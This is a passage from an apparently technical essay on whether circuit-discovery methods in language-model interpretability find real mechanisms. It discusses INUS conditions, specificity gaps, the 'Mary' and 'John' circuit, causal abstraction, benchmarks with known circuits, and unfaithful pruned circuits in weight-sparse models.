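Claims further down the table are harder to establish, but a set can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a head may perform a step of the algorithm but be unnecessary because a backup component can take over if the head is removed.

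### Parts of sufficient conditions

In the six-component example, A, C, D and E reach the 80 percent threshold, but the intact model doesn't need A because B can supply the same signal. This case fits an account of causes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave in 1965, using the example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. These three conditions together are enough to start a fire, but the other two without the short circuit are not. The house could also have caught fire from something else, such as an overturned oil stove. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

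Component A is an INUS condition because it gives only 4 of the 10 units of signal by itself, the set's signal falls from 9 to 5 without it, and other sets also pass. If a set passes but no smaller part of it does, every member is at least an INUS condition. Pruning can therefore establish a modest causal claim.

For something to have caused an effect on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition that excludes it was present at the time. If the stove had also overturned, the short circuit would not count as a cause of the fire. A fails this requirement in the intact model because B, C, D and E are all present and are sufficient without it. A set can therefore consist entirely of INUS conditions without showing which components produced the answer in the intact model.

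### Circuits that damage every task

A claim of specificity needs a comparison between tasks, which Li and Subramani made in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with a specificity gap. For a task T it is

gap = (accuracy lost on T when T's circuit is ablated) − (average accuracy lost on T when another task's circuit is ablated).

A gap near zero means that removing any of the circuits does about the same damage to T. They computed the gap on 200 held-out prompts per task, for six tasks and five models, using the circuits they had pooled across prompts.

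| Units in the circuit | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were hardly specific. Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent, because the pooled circuit contained few of the neurons that matter on any one prompt. On the "Mary" and "John" task, ablating the pooled neurons did not change accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

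In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing those for addition reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed performance on other tasks nearly as much as on the task itself, or more.

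The 0.7-point gap may overstate the problem for greedy extraction. These circuits include many whole MLP blocks, so removing any of them may bring accuracy close to zero, and the gap would then have to be small. A set of eight heads could be more specific, and the RelP circuits, which contain more heads, did have a larger gap of 5.4 points. But that is still small, and the researchers reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

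They also suggest that shared components may be a property of the model rather than a failure of the search. A network that uses the same copying operation for many tasks would have overlapping circuits even if every search were perfect. In that case the components are part of the mechanism, but calling them "the addition circuit" is misleading.

Some models have components that are specific to a task. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for proofs that need one logical rule with circuits for proofs that combine several. In a weight-sparse model, ablating the components found only in the combined-proof circuits lowered accuracy on those proofs but left accuracy on single-rule proofs mostly intact. A claim of specificity needs this kind of evidence, which requires only a few related tasks and some extra runs.

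### Previous-token heads and comparing years

Even a search that begins from the task can miss the components that matter most. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu gave three language models 500 prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 41. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the starting year's final digits. Xu compared these heads with previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one and are useful in many kinds of text. All three models answered 99.6 percent of the prompts correctly when intact.

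| Model | Accuracy lost without the task-selected heads | Accuracy lost without the previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 68.6 points | 0 points |
| OLMo 1B | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | 4.6 points | 6.0 points |

The general heads mattered more than the task-selected ones only in OLMoE, and that result is weak. Xu removed eight general heads, all previous-token heads, but only five task-selected ones. Removing the task-selected heads also lowered the logit difference more, by 2.33 compared with 2.21 for the previous-token heads.

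Two of Xu's other tasks give better evidence. When OLMoE had to continue sequences such as days of the week, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 57.6 points, while removing the task-selected heads lowered it by 1.7. When it had to recall which person lives in which city, accuracy fell by 37.6 points without the previous-token heads and by 9.2 without the task-selected heads. The same general heads therefore supported three different tasks in this model. On the "Mary" and "John" task, however, removing them raised accuracy by 26 points.

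Xu chose heads by where they attend, so these results don't show that greedy extraction would miss the previous-token heads. Ranking heads by the drop would probably find them. The task does need these heads, but a researcher could easily mistake them for a mechanism specific to that task.

### Changing the whole to change the part

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test to separate the parts of a mechanism from its background conditions. Changing a part has to change what the whole does, and making the whole do something different has to change what the part does. Stopping a person's heart stops them from remembering words, but asking them to remember words barely affects their heartbeat. By this test, the heart is a background condition of memory and not part of its mechanism.

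Ablation tests only the first direction. To test the second, a researcher can record what each retained component does while the model performs the task, then change the task and record it again. For example, they could compare where an attention head attends in sentences that repeat a name and in sentences that don't. This takes only a few ordinary runs of the model and no ablation.

Craver's requirement can be too strict for a reused component. A previous-token head may behave the same way on almost any text and still supply an essential step in one task. It would look like background in a test that changes only the task. A better test also changes the information the head should carry, such as which token came before.

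### What each head in a circuit does

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary" and "John" task is the strongest case for reading a set of heads as a mechanism. They proposed a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. They then assigned each class of heads a function in this algorithm and looked for evidence that it performs that function.

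| Class of heads | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record "John" at the position after its first appearance | They attend mostly to the previous token, including in random text |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", find the first one | In random text, they attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | Find the first "John" through the record left at the next position | They show matching and copying on repeated random sequences |
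| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Disrupting their signal makes the name movers attend more to "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to | They copy the name in over 95 percent of tests, against under 20 percent for an average head |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to | They do so in 98 percent of tests, against 12 percent for an average head |
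| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers are missing | Their direct effect on the answer appears after the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these connections with path patching, which replaces the signal one head sends to another with the signal it would send on a different sentence, while leaving the first head's other routes unchanged. This tests the connection between two heads, whereas ablating a head removes its effect on everything.

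Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. When they instead changed the name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 percent. These earlier heads therefore pass on mainly the position.

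The evidence is uneven. Wang and colleagues didn't use the weights to check whether duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions, or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model can't do the task when all the blocks after the first layer are removed.

Attention patterns alone would have been poor evidence for these roles. In Pythia 1B, Xu found five heads that attend to the correct name as name movers do, but ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points. Wang and colleagues' copying and path-patching tests are therefore stronger evidence.

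If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as in the proposed algorithm, then repeating "Mary" should also cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Adding a sentence about "John" instead lowered it to 0.4 percent, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but a list of the 26 heads alone would not have predicted the result.

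### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns such experiments into a formal standard. It compares the network with a simpler causal model, here a short algorithm, and maps each of the algorithm's variables to particular components of the network. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching components.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. Let D be the position of the repeated name, first or second, and suppose the algorithm answers with the name in the other position.

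1. Run the base prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". D is "second", so the answer is "Mary".
2. Run a source prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". D is "first".
3. Return to the base prompt, but set D to its value from the source prompt. The algorithm now answers with the second name, "John".
4. Run the network on the base prompt with the components mapped to D set to their outputs on the source prompt. If they carry D, the network should also answer "John".

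An ordinary ablation shows only that the right answer disappears. An interchange has to produce a particular wrong answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two agree:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[network(b, D from s) = algorithm(b, D from s)],

where b is the base prompt, s is the source prompt, N is the number of pairs, and the bracket counts as 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise.

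A perfect score leaves two gaps. First, components outside the mapping may also affect the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match an algorithm under interchanges and found that supposedly unused components still influenced the output. A complete test therefore also interchanges the unmapped components and checks that the answer stays the same.

A high score for one algorithm does not rule out an incompatible one, which may score just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns of this problem and cites work in which very flexible mappings gave convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The risk is smaller when the units are whole heads, because the researcher can't reshape a head to fit the algorithm. But the researcher still has to state the rival algorithms and find prompts on which they give different answers.

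### Networks with known algorithms

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so a search result can't be checked against it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides models with known circuits by compiling human-written programs into transformer weights. In the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, one MLP block marks each x and one attention head averages the marks. The other layers do nothing, so any search result that includes them is wrong.

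Compiled transformers are unusually easy to search because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known algorithms. Training penalised a network if an interchange on a component mapped to the algorithm gave the wrong result, or if an interchange on any other component changed the answer. Their benchmark has 86 such models.

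On the 16 main models, ACDC recovered the true connections significantly better than a learned mask over components. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown this difference. ACDC did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients, and better than ordinary attribution patching. Good searches can therefore recover a real mechanism, at least in a small network that performs one task.

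Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on these models will also fail on large ones. This doesn't follow for gradient methods, because the special training left unusually small gradients, which may explain some of the failures. The choice of ablation mattered here too, since only the intended components had an effect with mean ablation, but others also did with zero ablation.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants circuits in larger, ordinary models. It adds small trainable units to an existing model and lets examples of one chosen behaviour update only some of them. Any circuit for that behaviour should then lie within this group. The researchers check this by ablation. A search that selects units outside the group is therefore wrong, but because the exact circuit remains unknown, the test can't confirm that every unit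 selected from inside the group is part of it.

Circuits found by hand are a weaker standard. *CircuitKIT* reports that three gradient methods fully recovered GPT-2 small's behaviour on the "Mary" and "John" task under one patching test, but found only 60 to 67 percent of the heads in the published circuit. When zeros replaced everything outside each method's set, the method with the best overlap recovered 22 percent of the behaviour, while the other two recovered 70 and 88 percent. Since the published circuit is itself incomplete, the missing heads may reflect errors in the search, in the published circuit, or in both.

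### Circuits small enough to read

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits people can follow by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The smallest circuits that met the error target were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall ability.

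One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many individual weights in weight-sparse models also have an understandable function, which is not true of ordinary models.

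These models have no independently known circuit, so Gao and colleagues could not check their extracted circuits against the true ones the way Gupta and colleagues did. Instead, they tested whether their interpretation of a circuit predicted the model's behaviour. In a circuit that closes nested lists, one attention head averages the number of opening brackets over the whole text. If that is how the model measures depth, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error of the kind their interpretation predicted.

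This is strong evidence for the algorithm claim, because the prediction concerns the intact model on new inputs. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations throughout the network wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

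The pruning step can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and pruned one for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female names. A circuit of about 30 units did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10. The nonsense task needed more units, which is some reassurance, but the pruned network was still performing a task that the original model had never learned.

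Pruning could also change a unit's function. In one circuit, a unit distinguished questions from statements, but in the intact model its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict which kind of sentence it was. A researcher who looked only at the pruned network would have wrongly concluded that the unit distinguished them in the intact model too.

Drori's third test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also pass by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target error. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits from those 77 runs almost never chose the right pronoun, although the intact model was right 81 percent of the time. These circuits were sufficient on the pruning prompts but used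 a different algorithm from the model's.

Drori replaced activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used means, so Drori's results don't directly refute their circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 units for a simple task. A reply to the post suggests that the false circuits may arise because a search that is allowed to ablate everything outside the set can find removals whose side effects cancel out. It proposes ablating many random or deliberately difficult subsets of the outside components instead, and requiring the answer to survive every ablation.

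A readable explanation can be wrong even when the true algorithm is known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders, trained substitutes that express a model's computations in terms of simpler features. In a small network that computes a logical function in several steps, the transcoder gave the right outputs but misdescribed how the network reached them, because it replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

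### Prediction and control

A pragmatic researcher could reply that it doesn't matter whether the set is the mechanism, as long as it is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network, which researchers build to answer chosen questions and judge by how well it answers them. There is then no single correct explanation, because researchers have different questions, such as how to predict the model's errors or how to edit it.

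This view is reasonable, but it supports greedy extraction less than it first seems to. The recovery test measures only what the model outputs when everything outside the set is ablated, and almost nobody uses a model in that condition. Drori's circuits passed this test but failed to predict the intact model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The test also does not show what else the components do. An engineer who tries to control the model by editing a component of the addition circuit needs to know this, because Li and Subramani's results suggest that the edit could damage unrelated tasks.

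Under the pragmatic standard, a researcher still does not need to explain every component. Someone who only wants to know when a model will close a list incorrectly can use the bracket-counting account without understanding the rest of the network. The account's successful predictions justify using it, even if a more detailed description exists.

Even a useful result needs to be compared with a case where there is no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. For greedy extraction, the equivalent test is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, or on a nonsense task like Drori's. If those searches reach the threshold with sets of about the same size, the small size of the original set is no evidence that the model contains a matching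 mechanism.
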